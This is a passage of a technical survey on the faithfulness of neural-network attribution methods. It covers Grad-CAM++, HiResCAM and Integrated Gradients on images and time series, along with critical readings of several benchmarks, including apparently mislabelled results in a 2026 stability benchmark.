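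### A second peak that the network ignores

Some networks end in global max pooling, which passes on only the highest activation in each map. Suppose a map has one peak of 5, another of 4.9 and zeros elsewhere. If the score is the map's maximum, it is 5, and the second peak has no influence on it. The gradient is 1 at the first peak and 0 everywhere else, so the channel's weight is $1/(2 + 9.9) = 0.084$. Grad-CAM++ multiplies the whole map by this weight, which gives the peaks 0.42 and 0.41, so the second gets 98% as much heat as the first.

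Grad-CAM gives the same ratio, because it also uses the same weight at every location. With global average pooling, the ratio would be correct, since both peaks would add to the score. VGG-16 is an intermediate case. It applies max pooling to 2-by-2 blocks before its fully connected layers, so up to three of the four activations in a block have no effect.

This failure is closely related to the strength for which Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM++: in their photographs of several dogs, it highlights all the dogs, while Grad-CAM misses some. But the correction for size only helps with dogs that activate different channels. When two dogs activate the same channel, both methods highlight both dogs, whether or not the rest of the network uses both. A map that highlights three dogs is therefore good evidence that the layer detected three dogs, but not that all three affected the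 score.

Whether the heat on the second peak is an error depends on what the heatmap is used for. If the first peak disappeared, the second would determine the score, which would fall only to 4.9. Someone trying to find every dog would want both peaks highlighted, but someone checking whether a diagnosis relied on a particular spot in a scan would not.

### The grid test

Testing for this kind of error requires a network in which part of the image provably cannot affect the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built one from ordinary classifiers. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classification head, so the score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They called this setting DiFull, for "fully disconnected".

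The bottom right photograph always showed the same class as the top left one. A method that only finds features of the class will highlight both, although only one can affect the score. Rao and colleagues measured the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct photograph. They computed 2,000 attributions per method on VGG11 and ResNet18, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. A uniform map scores 0.25, and a map that splits all its attribution equally between the two photographs of the same class scores 0.5.

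They also applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. Normally, Grad-CAM++ explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network, which is harder. For comparison, they ran an ordinary grid test with four different classes, in which every photograph can influence every score.

| Method | Disconnected grid | Ordinary grid |
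|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Nearly perfect at every layer | Poor at the input, good at the last layer |
| Grad-CAM | Highlights both photographs of the class at the last layer | Very poor at the input, good at the last layer |
| Grad-CAM++ | Highlights both photographs of the class at the last layer | Very poor at the input, better but inconsistent at the last layer |
| LayerCAM | Nearly perfect at every layer | Weak and noisy at the input, inconsistent at the last layer |

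The table includes results for Grad-CAM++, although the main text illustrates the repeated class with a Grad-CAM example. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* reports in its supplement that every activation-based method except LayerCAM highlighted both photographs on the disconnected grid. It also reports that on the ordinary grid with VGG11, activation-based methods other than Grad-CAM located the right photograph poorly for about half the dataset, even at the last layer. Grad-CAM++ may do poorly here partly because it drops negative gradients, so it cannot subtract channels that respond to the other three classes.

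At the input layer, these methods mostly traced edges in all four photographs, whatever their class. The methods' median score on the ordinary grid was below that of a uniform map. Early channels respond to edges everywhere, and giving each channel a single weight cannot make the map specific to one photograph. Applying Grad-CAM++ to an early layer to get a sharper picture is therefore a bad idea.

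Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to succeed on the disconnected grid, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero and the method therefore cannot give it any credit. Rao and colleagues point out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not show whether the credit inside the correct photograph is in the right place. On the ordinary grid, input-level Integrated Gradients placed positive attributions outside the correct photograph almost as readily as inside it.

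Blurring those attributions helped considerably. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients at the input, smoothed with a 257-pixel-wide kernel on 448-by-448-pixel images, located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring slightly lowered the score on the disconnected grid, because it spreads credit across the borders.

The disconnected network is artificial, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. An ordinary ResNet averages over the whole grid, so every location influences the score. They got very similar results with a version that kept the separate heads but let neighbouring photographs influence each other near the borders. Their extended paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same trends in seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. The most important practical case is a network that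 has learned to look at one fixed part of the image.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a masked network of roughly that kind. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently zeroed the connections from the bottom nine rows of the 14-row grid to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The right class was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

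The test used two sets of 100 images. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the part the network could not see. In one set, each image joins two photographs, and in the other, the images came from an image generator. The table gives the map's size in the unseen part as a percentage of its total size, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score 49%.

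| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is the most direct evidence about Grad-CAM++. On both sets, Grad-CAM++ put more heat in the unseen part than Grad-CAM did, and the gap is well beyond sampling error. Score-CAM does not use gradients. It masks the image with each channel's map and sets the channel's weight from the resulting score. Its maps also put heat in the unseen part, which suggests that the main cause is the shared weight rather than the gradients.

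Their theorem about untrained networks covers only Grad-CAM. They proved that in a network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer, a cell the network cannot use has a positive expected value if there are more than 20 filters and the image is not black there. This is partly because of the final ReLU. Before it, such a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting the negative values to zero makes the average positive. A positive average does not mean that every random network highlights the unseen part.

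### HiResCAM and the case against averaging

HiResCAM avoids the shared weight by multiplying each activation by its own gradient and then adding up the channels:

$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object that averaging the gradients erases differences between locations. After averaging, each channel can contribute only a scaled copy of its activation map, possibly with every sign reversed. The result cannot show that the network uses a pattern as evidence for the class in one place and against it in another. This part of their argument applies equally to Grad-CAM++.

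HiResCAM is provably exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The raw score is then a constant plus the sum of each activation times its weight. The gradient for each activation equals its weight, so the cells of the map add up to the score minus the constant. The final ReLU hides the cells that lowered the score.

The table applies HiResCAM to the three small examples, alongside the two Grad-CAM methods and LayerCAM, which keeps only positive gradients.

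| Example | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heat when a channel with $gS = 2$ splits in two | None | Up by a third | None | None |
| Heat where channels cancel, relative to the real evidence | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Heat on the ignored peak, relative to the other peak | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

In their experiments, Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM only with Grad-CAM, using photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. The mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 by definition, because they defined those locations by the same calculation as HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's distances therefore measure how far it departs from the exact breakdown of the score.

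Grad-CAM nevertheless overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Online workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object should not be used to judge whether an explanation is correct, since a network may recognise a train by its tracks. In their chest scan examples, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and body wall to predict lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

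HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG. In these networks the gradient is only a local slope, so HiResCAM gives zero wherever the score has levelled off. Enlarging its grid to the size of the image can also mislead. In the masked VGG, its map was blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was unable to affect the output. The other pixels in the blank area could still affect it through the wide receptive fields of the cells above them. Eshghi and colleagues also warn that methods with finer spatial detail can amplify noise.

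In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ drops the channels with negative weights, so it can highlight regions where channels cancel, which makes plain Grad-CAM more faithful for these networks.

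## Sequences: correlation between time steps

A monitor that records a patient's temperature every five minutes takes 288 readings a day, and most of them are nearly the same as the one before. An attribution method can therefore split credit arbitrarily between neighbouring readings throughout the series, as it can between duplicated features.

Suppose the correct prediction is the latest reading, on a standardized scale, and consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.99. A model that uses the previous reading has a mean squared error of 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02, or 2% of the variance. Noise in the target can hide such a small difference, so two training runs may produce models that use different time steps. Integrated Gradients correctly identifies the time step each model uses, but that may not be the one that determines the correct prediction.

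The total importance of a short stretch of time is steadier than the importance of each time step, just as the total for two copies was the same in every model. *InteDisUX* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore sums Integrated Gradients over segments, which preserves completeness. It starts with short segments of equal length and merges neighbours as long as the segments stay distinct and a faithfulness score does not fall. The score is the drop in the network's confidence in the correct class when the most important segment is reversed in time. Reversal changes only the order of the readings, so it avoids inserting zeros. The method was more faithful than three methods based on LIME on all 12 datasets, but it had an advantage because its merging rule uses the same score.

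### What zero means in a recording

The usual baseline for a time series is all zeros. If a heart rate climbs from 120 to 150 beats per minute, the series halfway along the straight-line path climbs from 60 to 75, which is normal at rest. A tenth of the way along, it climbs from 12 to 15, which would hardly ever appear in training data from living patients. The last reading is always 25% above the first, so the path never includes a series that starts at a normal resting rate and still reaches 150. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object to the straight-line path because it preserves the relationships between time steps and passes through inputs unlike the training data.

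When a model detects a rise between two time steps, the overall level of the series can dominate the attributions. Suppose the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, with $x_1 = 120$ and $x_2 = 150$. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns −120 to $x_1$ and 150 to $x_2$. These add up to the output of 30, but their size mostly reflects the level, which has no effect on the output. With a baseline of 120 at both steps, the attributions are 0 and 30.

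Zero can also be a meaningful reading. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses faults in light aircraft from 15 sensors. It scales each sensor's readings to between 0 and 1 and uses a baseline of zeros, so the baseline is each sensor's lowest reading. If oil pressure falls to the bottom of its range, Integrated Gradients assigns that reading no importance, although low oil pressure may be the sign of the fault.

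### Wrong steps and sudden jumps

An explanation of a single prediction fails if it highlights the wrong time steps, or the wrong sensors at the right time. When a model makes a new prediction every few minutes, the explanation can also change abruptly from one prediction to the next. These two problems need separate tests because either can occur without the other.

A jump in the map between time steps is correct if the situation has changed. If a blood test arrives at 10:05 and raises the predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.7, the 10:05 map should differ from the 10:00 map. But the map can also change when the situation has not. If a model uses only the latest reading, all the credit goes to the 10:00 reading at 10:00 and to the 10:05 reading at 10:05. The two maps have nothing in common when compared by clock time, but they are identical when compared by the age of the readings.

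A jump is suspicious if the maps differ under both comparisons even though the inputs and output barely changed. The model may still be the cause, as with the alarm that takes the maximum of two thermometers. A drift score such as ERI-T, a 2026 measure of how much explanations change over time, can't show that the drift is an error without the changes in inputs and output for comparison.

Sometimes the change in a score needs explaining. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, a study of datacentre monitoring, that an anomaly probability of 0.80 can belong to a fault that is getting worse, holding steady or clearing up. Completeness offers a simple way to tell these apart. If two consecutive explanations use the same baseline, subtracting the earlier attributions from the later ones, reading by reading, gives attributions that add up to the change in the score,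 because the baseline output cancels.

*Delta-XAI* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a more elaborate method, SWING, which uses past observations in the integration path. In Rajkumar and colleagues' version, the baselines are windows of the same recording that end a few observations earlier, so they are inputs that really occurred. *DeltaSHAP* instead uses Shapley values to explain changes in patients' predicted risk.

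Rajkumar and colleagues compared SWING with simply subtracting zero-baseline maps, using 50 windows of synthetic temperature data. They masked up to eight of each method's top-ranked readings and measured how much the difference between the two consecutive scores shrank. On average, it shrank by 0.024 for subtraction and grew by 0.015 for SWING. The test used one trained model and masked readings with zeros, the same baseline that the subtraction method uses. The results give no reason to prefer SWING, but the test is too small to rule it out.

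### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) ran the first broad test of whether attributions identify the informative time steps and features in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 synthetic datasets, mostly with 50 features and 50 time steps. In most of them, they shifted a block of readings up for one class and down for the other, so they knew which readings were informative. They trained recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, then applied a range of attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to those with over 95% accuracy.

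The methods often found the informative time steps but highlighted nearly all the features at those steps, including uninformative ones. The results were often close to a random ranking. Maps from a network that treated the whole series as an image picked out the right features, but maps from a temporal network on the same data did not. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the maps fail when time and features are mixed, but did not determine the exact mechanism.

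Redundancy may explain why the methods missed some of the informative readings. In the simplest datasets, the shift is 1 in either direction and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. One informative reading identifies the class 84% of the time, and the average of three does so 96% of the time. The larger blocks contain more than 875 informative readings, so a model could ignore almost all of them and still be accurate. Redundancy does not explain why the methods gave credit to uninformative features.

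Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and features separately. It masks one time step at a time and adds up how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps that matter, it does the same with each feature, then multiplies the step and feature scores. With plain gradients on a temporal convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was fixed, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The maps are still far from accurate, and the method has to recompute the map many times.

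### When opposite contributions cancel

Real recordings have no known informative block, so later researchers masked the top-ranked readings together and measured the change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues show that this test can give the worse ranking a higher score. Suppose four readings independently contribute 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to a probability.

| Readings removed | Change when both go at once | Sum of the changes, one at a time |
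|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first pair matters more, but its effects cancel. To avoid this, Jang and colleagues remove readings one by one and add up the size of every change. Their cumulative prediction difference is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x^{\uparrow}_k) - F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

where $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the input without the $k$ readings that have the largest absolute attributions, and the norm adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. Higher is better. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum with the smallest attributions removed first, so lower is better.

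The choice of measure reverses the ranking of methods. The table gives results for a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. ExtremalMask and ContraLSP learn which readings they can alter without changing the prediction much, and TimeX++ trains a second model to imitate the network.

| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
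|---|---|---|
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed value | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by absolute value | 97.4% | 0.342 |

Ranking by signed value first removes the readings that support the prediction, so each removal shifts the prediction in the same direction and the ranking scores well on the old measure. Jang and colleagues note that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also discard negative values, and that discarding them from Integrated Gradients would have made it look like the best method available. Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored better on CPD than all the newer methods they tested on these records. Kim et al. also found that Integrated Gradients can outperform recent methods once adapted to explain changes over time, although both papers have ties to the same company, AITRICS.

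CPD has weaknesses of its own. Removing only supporting readings can push a probability close to 0, where further removals barely change it. Alternating between supporting and opposing readings keeps the probability in the middle, so each removal has a larger effect. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could inflate the score this way. Setting one reading in a smooth series to zero also creates a spike, and the network's reaction to the spike counts towards the score. Replacing readings with zeros also favours methods that use zeros as their baseline.

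### TIMING's segment-based path

TIMING changes the path so that only part of the series fades at a time:

1. Choose random segments, each a run of consecutive readings from one sensor, and keep them at their actual values.
2. Fade all the other readings to a fraction $a$ of their values, and compute the gradient there.
3. Discard the gradients of the readings that stayed in place.
4. Repeat with new segments at each point along the path. Average each reading's gradients over the times it faded, and multiply by its value.

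If $M$ is 1 for readings that fade and 0 for those that stay, the attribution of sensor $d$ at time $t$ is

$$x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_M\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(a\,M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)\;\Big|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]da$$

where $\odot$ multiplies reading by reading. For the intensive-care records, which have 32 variables and 48 hourly steps, the default is 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps. By a rough calculation, about 60% of the readings stay in place at any one time, so the intermediate inputs are closer to real records than uniformly faded ones.

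However, TIMING does not guarantee completeness, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each of the two redundant readings 0.5. Suppose that while one reading fades, the other stays in place half the time. Whenever it stays, the output is already at its maximum and the fading reading gets no attribution, so each gets 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1. For $x_1x_2$ at the same point, each gets 0.75 and the total is 1.5. If all the other readings always stayed in place, TIMING would be the same as deleting one reading at a time, which misses redundant features altogether.

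Keeping whole segments limits this problem for neighbouring time steps, since a reading tends to fade together with its near copies. It doesn't help when two sensors duplicate each other, because TIMING draws segments for each sensor separately. On MIMIC-III, with zeros as the replacement values, CPD was 0.342 for Integrated Gradients, at most 0.354 when random single readings were kept, and 0.366 when segments were kept. With averages as the replacement values, the scores were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177. The standard errors were 0.021 and 0.011, so these differences may be noise.

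The next table gives CPD after masking 10% of the readings. "Best newer method" is the highest score among ExtremalMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and task | Best newer method, zeros | Integrated Gradients, zeros | TIMING, zeros | Integrated Gradients, averages | TIMING, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 0.305 | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
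| PAM, physical activity | 0.380 | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler, valve faults | 0.496 | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Epilepsy, seizures | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Wafer, manufacturing faults | 0.202 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer, which of two freezers | 0.216 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

Integrated Gradients beats the newer methods in every row, usually by a wide margin. TIMING's further gain is large for Boiler and Wafer and modest elsewhere. For Freezer, the gain is only 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.11. TIMING is also fast, at 0.04 seconds per patient record.

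The newer methods did better on a different test, the synthetic Switch-Feature data, in which a hidden state determines which of three features affects the label at each moment. ContraLSP recovered these features with a recall score of 0.851, against 0.434 for TIMING and 0.433 for Integrated Gradients, while TIMING had the highest CPD. A network may not use every feature that generated the labels, so recall partly measures agreement with the data, while CPD measures the network's response. The 2020 benchmark also scored methods against known locations, which helps explain why Integrated Gradients did so much worse on it.

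### Predicting organ failure at every step

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) looks for jumps between consecutive predictions, which none of these tests covers. The model it studies predicts every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient will develop circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. The input has 231 clinical variables and 2,016 time steps, or seven days. The model is causal, meaning each prediction can use only current and past readings.

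Explaining each of a patient's 2,016 predictions separately takes one map of 2,016 by 231 values per prediction, or about 939 million values in total for one class. Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to two patients. For the methods that explain one prediction at a time, including Integrated Gradients, they compared maps from two consecutive time steps, 199 and 200 for Patient A and 1099 and 1100 for Patient B. Both patients were in circulatory failure at the time.

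The first failure mode concerns models with an output at every time step. The maps differed markedly between consecutive steps, although a patient's condition should change little within five minutes. The gradient methods assigned most of the importance to the current step and almost none to earlier ones, so the maps revealed little about how the patient's failure developed. There was also no obvious way to combine thousands of maps into one account. Some deletion methods even assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. A causal model cannot use later readings, so either the calculation is wrong or the model is not causal.

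The second failure mode is that importance scores don't vary smoothly over time. Temporal Integrated Gradients, a variant for time series, assigned most of the importance to one or two variables. FIT, which measures how new readings shift the predicted distribution, produced abrupt changes in importance. RETAIN, a network with built-in importance weights, gave smoother results but mostly highlighted readings after the failure had begun.

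Yadav and Subbian instead recommend methods that learn a mask over the whole series. DynaMask blurs or averages the masked readings and is trained to give smooth, sparse masks. ExtremalMask also learns the values that replace the masked readings. Both gave smoother maps for the two patients, with higher importance shortly before or near the onset of failure.

That evidence does not show that the masks describe the model better. DynaMask's training rewards smoothness, so we should expect smooth results. Both mask methods produced only one map for the whole stay, so their maps could not jump between predictions. On the MIMIC-III records, where Jang and colleagues measured the network's response, DynaMask had a CPD of 0.052 and ExtremalMask 0.204, against 0.342 for Integrated Gradients. Those results came from a different network that made one prediction per patient, but they are a reason for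 caution.

The near-empty maps may also be correct. If the latest reading almost repeats the earlier ones, a model can rely on it alone, and a faithful map will then assign no importance to the earlier readings. Someone who wants to know how the patient deteriorated could compare predictions over several hours, or subtract maps that are further apart in time.

Yadav and Subbian chose the two patients because they had complete records and more than one period of failure. They judged the maps by eye and gave no figure for how much the maps, the readings or the predicted risk changed in those five minutes. The task also includes only predictions made while a patient is not yet in failure, so the steps they chose may lie outside what the model learned to predict. Two patients are enough to show that consecutive maps can differ sharply, but not how often this happens or whether the method, the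 model or a real change is responsible.

### Class activation maps over time

Class activation maps carry over easily to one-dimensional convolutional networks, where each cell of the grid is a position in time. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016) was an early example. *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) notes that the network must end in global average pooling, as it must for images. Grad-CAM does not require this pooling.

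The map has one value per time step, however many sensors there are. *dCAM* (2022) points out that it shows when the evidence occurred but not which sensor supplied it. In *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024), which analyses recordings of rehabilitation exercises, each score describes a whole pose, so the map can direct a therapist to a moment in the exercise but not to a joint.

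A literature search found no study that isolates Grad-CAM++ on one-dimensional networks. The closest is the sports-video experiment in the original paper, which used sequences of images as inputs. The only change the formula needs is to sum over time instead of over the image. If the layer feeds global average pooling directly, the result is again close to a class activation map without the negative channels. With 128 channels and a raw score of 20, a channel contributes 0.16 on average, which lowers its coefficient only from 0.50 to 0.46. Losing the negative channels could matter more. In a heart recording, for example, a channel that responds to normal beats may count against "abnormal", and Grad-CAM++ cannot subtract it.

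Enlarging a Grad-CAM++ map to the length of the input blurs it in time. A network that halves the length five times turns 2,048 steps into 64 cells, one for every 32 steps. If a single cell is active, linear interpolation spreads its value over about 64 steps, even if the cause was a spike lasting one step. Neighbouring steps then get similar values whether or not they affected the output similarly, so the map's smoothness is not evidence that it is correct.

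Wei and colleagues applied the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion (a deletion test with a sliding window) to the same aircraft network. They averaged the results over 30 correctly classified flights per fault and treated the highest-scoring 10% of time steps as critical. The table shows where those steps lay, as percentages of the flight.

| Fault | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
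|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough-running engine | 48–90% | 34–82% | 18–88% | 28–56% |
| Cracked or failed cylinder | 41–90% | 0–66% | 16–90% | 12–22% |
| Cracked or loose baffle | 23–90% | 0–93% | 20–90% | 78–87% |
| Engine failure or fire | 29–86% | 33–74% | 25–86% | 62–84% |
| Cylinder compression | 30–90% | 33–100% | 22–90% | 0–9% |

The critical steps make up a tenth of the flight but are reported as a range of 0–93%, so they must be scattered. Reporting ranges makes the evidence look more continuous than it is. For the compression fault, occlusion highlights only the start of the flight, which the other three methods leave out entirely. Wei and colleagues suggest that such mechanical faults leave early traces, which could help with early warning, but the comparison doesn't show whether occlusion or the other methods are right.

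## Scoring the stability of explanations: what the 2026 benchmark shows

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) write that gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM++ "break under redundancy and temporal variation". Few published claims cover both methods so directly. They make the claim while summarizing earlier work, with no citation or result beside it, so any support must come from their theory and from ERI-Bench, their benchmark based on a score called the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI).

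### Four axioms and a score

ERI measures how much an explanation moves after a change that should not matter much. Sengupta and colleagues state four axioms for a reliable explanation:

1. Noise: a slight change to the input changes the explanation only slightly.
2. Redundancy: when one feature becomes a copy of another, merging the two leaves the explanation consistent.
3. Model updates: similar versions of a model, such as consecutive checkpoints saved during training, have similar explanations.
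4. Distribution: a small shift in the data changes the average explanation only slightly.

The benchmark paper's introduction places stability over time under the fourth axiom, but the axiom's formal version compares only the average explanations for two sets of data. An average does not depend on the order of the inputs, so a method can satisfy this axiom even if its explanations change sharply from one moment to the next.

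The score depends on the drift $\Delta$, the average distance $d$ between the explanation $A(x)$ and the explanation after the change, $A'$:

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[d(A(x), A')\big]$$

No drift gives a score of 1, a drift of 1 gives 0.5, and a drift of 9 gives 0.1. With Euclidean distance as the measure of drift, predicting a price in cents instead of euros multiplies the attributions, and therefore the drift, by 100. For noise, the benchmark divides the distance by the size of the original explanation. For time, it uses cosine distance, which compares only the relative sizes and signs of the attributions.

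To test redundancy, Sengupta and colleagues turn feature $j$ gradually into a copy of feature $i$:

$$x_j = \alpha x_i + Z\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}$$

Here $Z$ is random noise unrelated to $x_i$. If both are standardized, $\alpha$ is the correlation between the two features. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the noise still has a weight of 0.44, and at $\alpha = 1$ the copy is exact.

The temporal score, ERI-T, applies the same formula to a sequence of $T$ inputs. If $d_t$ is the distance between the explanations of inputs $t$ and $t+1$, the drift is the average of these distances:

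$$\Delta_T = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{T-1}}{T-1}, \qquad \text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta_T}$$

If consecutive explanations are 0.05 apart on average, the score is 0.95.

### The benchmark and its results for Integrated Gradients

| Data | Task | Network |
|---|---|---|
| EEG, recordings of electrical brain activity | Classify microstates, which are brief stable patterns | Two fully connected layers of 128 units |
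| UCI HAR, phone motion sensors | Recognise activities such as walking and sitting | Two fully connected layers of 128 units |
| Norwegian electricity load | Forecast hourly demand in five zones | Two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Classify the object | ResNet-18 |

Sengupta and colleagues averaged the results over ten random initialisations and used 500 random samples for each estimate. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros. The other methods were DeepLIFT, permutation importance, random attributions, a version of SHAP for neural networks, two measures of statistical dependence (mutual information and HSIC), and the researchers' own method, MCIR. The comparison did not include Grad-CAM++.

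The main results table gives these values for Integrated Gradients:

| Change | EEG | Activity | Electricity load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.9968 | 0.9966 | 0.9977 |
| Redundancy | 0.9709 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| Time | 0.0236 | 0.0034 | 0.9486 |
| Checkpoints | 0.6824 | 0.3227 | 0.9309 |

Sengupta and colleagues label these values as drift in the table's heading, so lower would be better. But in the appendices they treat most of the same numbers as reliability scores, for which higher is better.

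### Drift or score?

For the EEG time value, the main text follows the heading, converting a drift of 0.0236 into a score of 0.977 and describing the explanations as highly coherent over time. But the appendix on the same recordings reports the table's values for Integrated Gradients as scores without converting them, giving about 0.997 for noise and about 0.68 for checkpoints. The appendices on activity and electricity load do the same with 0.996, 0.32 and 0.93.

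A comparison of the datasets later in the paper shows which reading Sengupta and colleagues used for their averages. It gives the differences between the datasets' average scores over seven methods, excluding the random one. MCIR, mutual information and HSIC each have the same time value on every dataset, so they cancel. The other four methods' time values add up to 0.5366 for EEG, 0.4471 for activity and 3.7088 for load. Dividing the differences between these sums by seven reproduces the published figures exactly, while converting each value from drift to score first reverses the sign of every difference.

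| Difference in average time score | Published | Values taken as scores | Values taken as drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG minus activity | +0.0128 | +0.0128 | −0.0084 |
| EEG minus load | −0.4532 | −0.4532 | +0.2202 |
| Activity minus load | −0.4660 | −0.4660 | +0.2286 |

The nine published differences for noise, redundancy and checkpoints also match if the values are read as scores and one negative SHAP value, −0.2885, is treated as positive. The negative value is itself a sign of mislabelling, because an average distance cannot be negative.

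The random attributions also suggest that the time values measure similarity rather than drift. Their time values lie between 0.002 and 0.006. If these values measured drift, random numbers would be almost perfectly steady over time, even though their values for noise lie between 6 and 33. If they measure similarity, values near zero are expected, because the lists of numbers being compared are unrelated.

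Even as scores, the time values cannot come from the published formula with cosine distance. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so $1/(1 + \Delta)$ cannot fall below one third. In several appendices, Sengupta and colleagues instead define the score as $1 - \Delta$. With cosine distance, this equals cosine similarity, which can be close to zero or negative. The most likely explanation is that most of the table holds values of $1 - \Delta$ under the wrong label. MCIR's row is an exception because its zeros stand for zero drift.

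The choice of reading completely changes the verdict on Integrated Gradients:

| Change | Scores if the table holds drift | Scores if the table holds scores |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 on all three datasets | 0.997 or higher |
| Redundancy | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.97 or higher |
| Time | 0.98 for EEG, 1.00 for activity, 0.51 for load | 0.02 for EEG, 0.003 for activity, 0.95 for load |

If the values measure drift, they support the claim about redundancy and, for electricity load, the claim about time. But Integrated Gradients would then be just as unstable under noise, although Sengupta and colleagues say it is partially stable there.

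If the values are scores, as the evidence suggests, redundancy barely affects Integrated Gradients. Its explanations change almost completely between consecutive EEG and activity inputs, but the appendix comparing the datasets describes both as non-sequential classification tasks. Consecutive rows may therefore not be consecutive in time, so there is no reason to expect similar explanations for them. On the load data, the only data used with a recurrent network, Integrated Gradients scores 0.95, slightly above DeepLIFT and permutation importance and clearly above SHAP.

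Another appendix does treat the EEG data as a sequence and reports smooth explanations, so the status of that dataset is also unclear. Sengupta and colleagues posted the preprint on 4 February 2026. Its public record shows no other version, and no correction seems to have appeared.

Some of the other results are clearly labelled as scores. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the noise and checkpoint scores are both 0.99, and the redundancy score is 0.81. Sengupta and colleagues call 0.81 moderately low and attribute it to repeated spatial patterns. In a small simulation with known causes, the redundancy score is 0.96. Neither redundancy score fits the description of a method that breaks under redundancy.

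### What the theory says about Integrated Gradients

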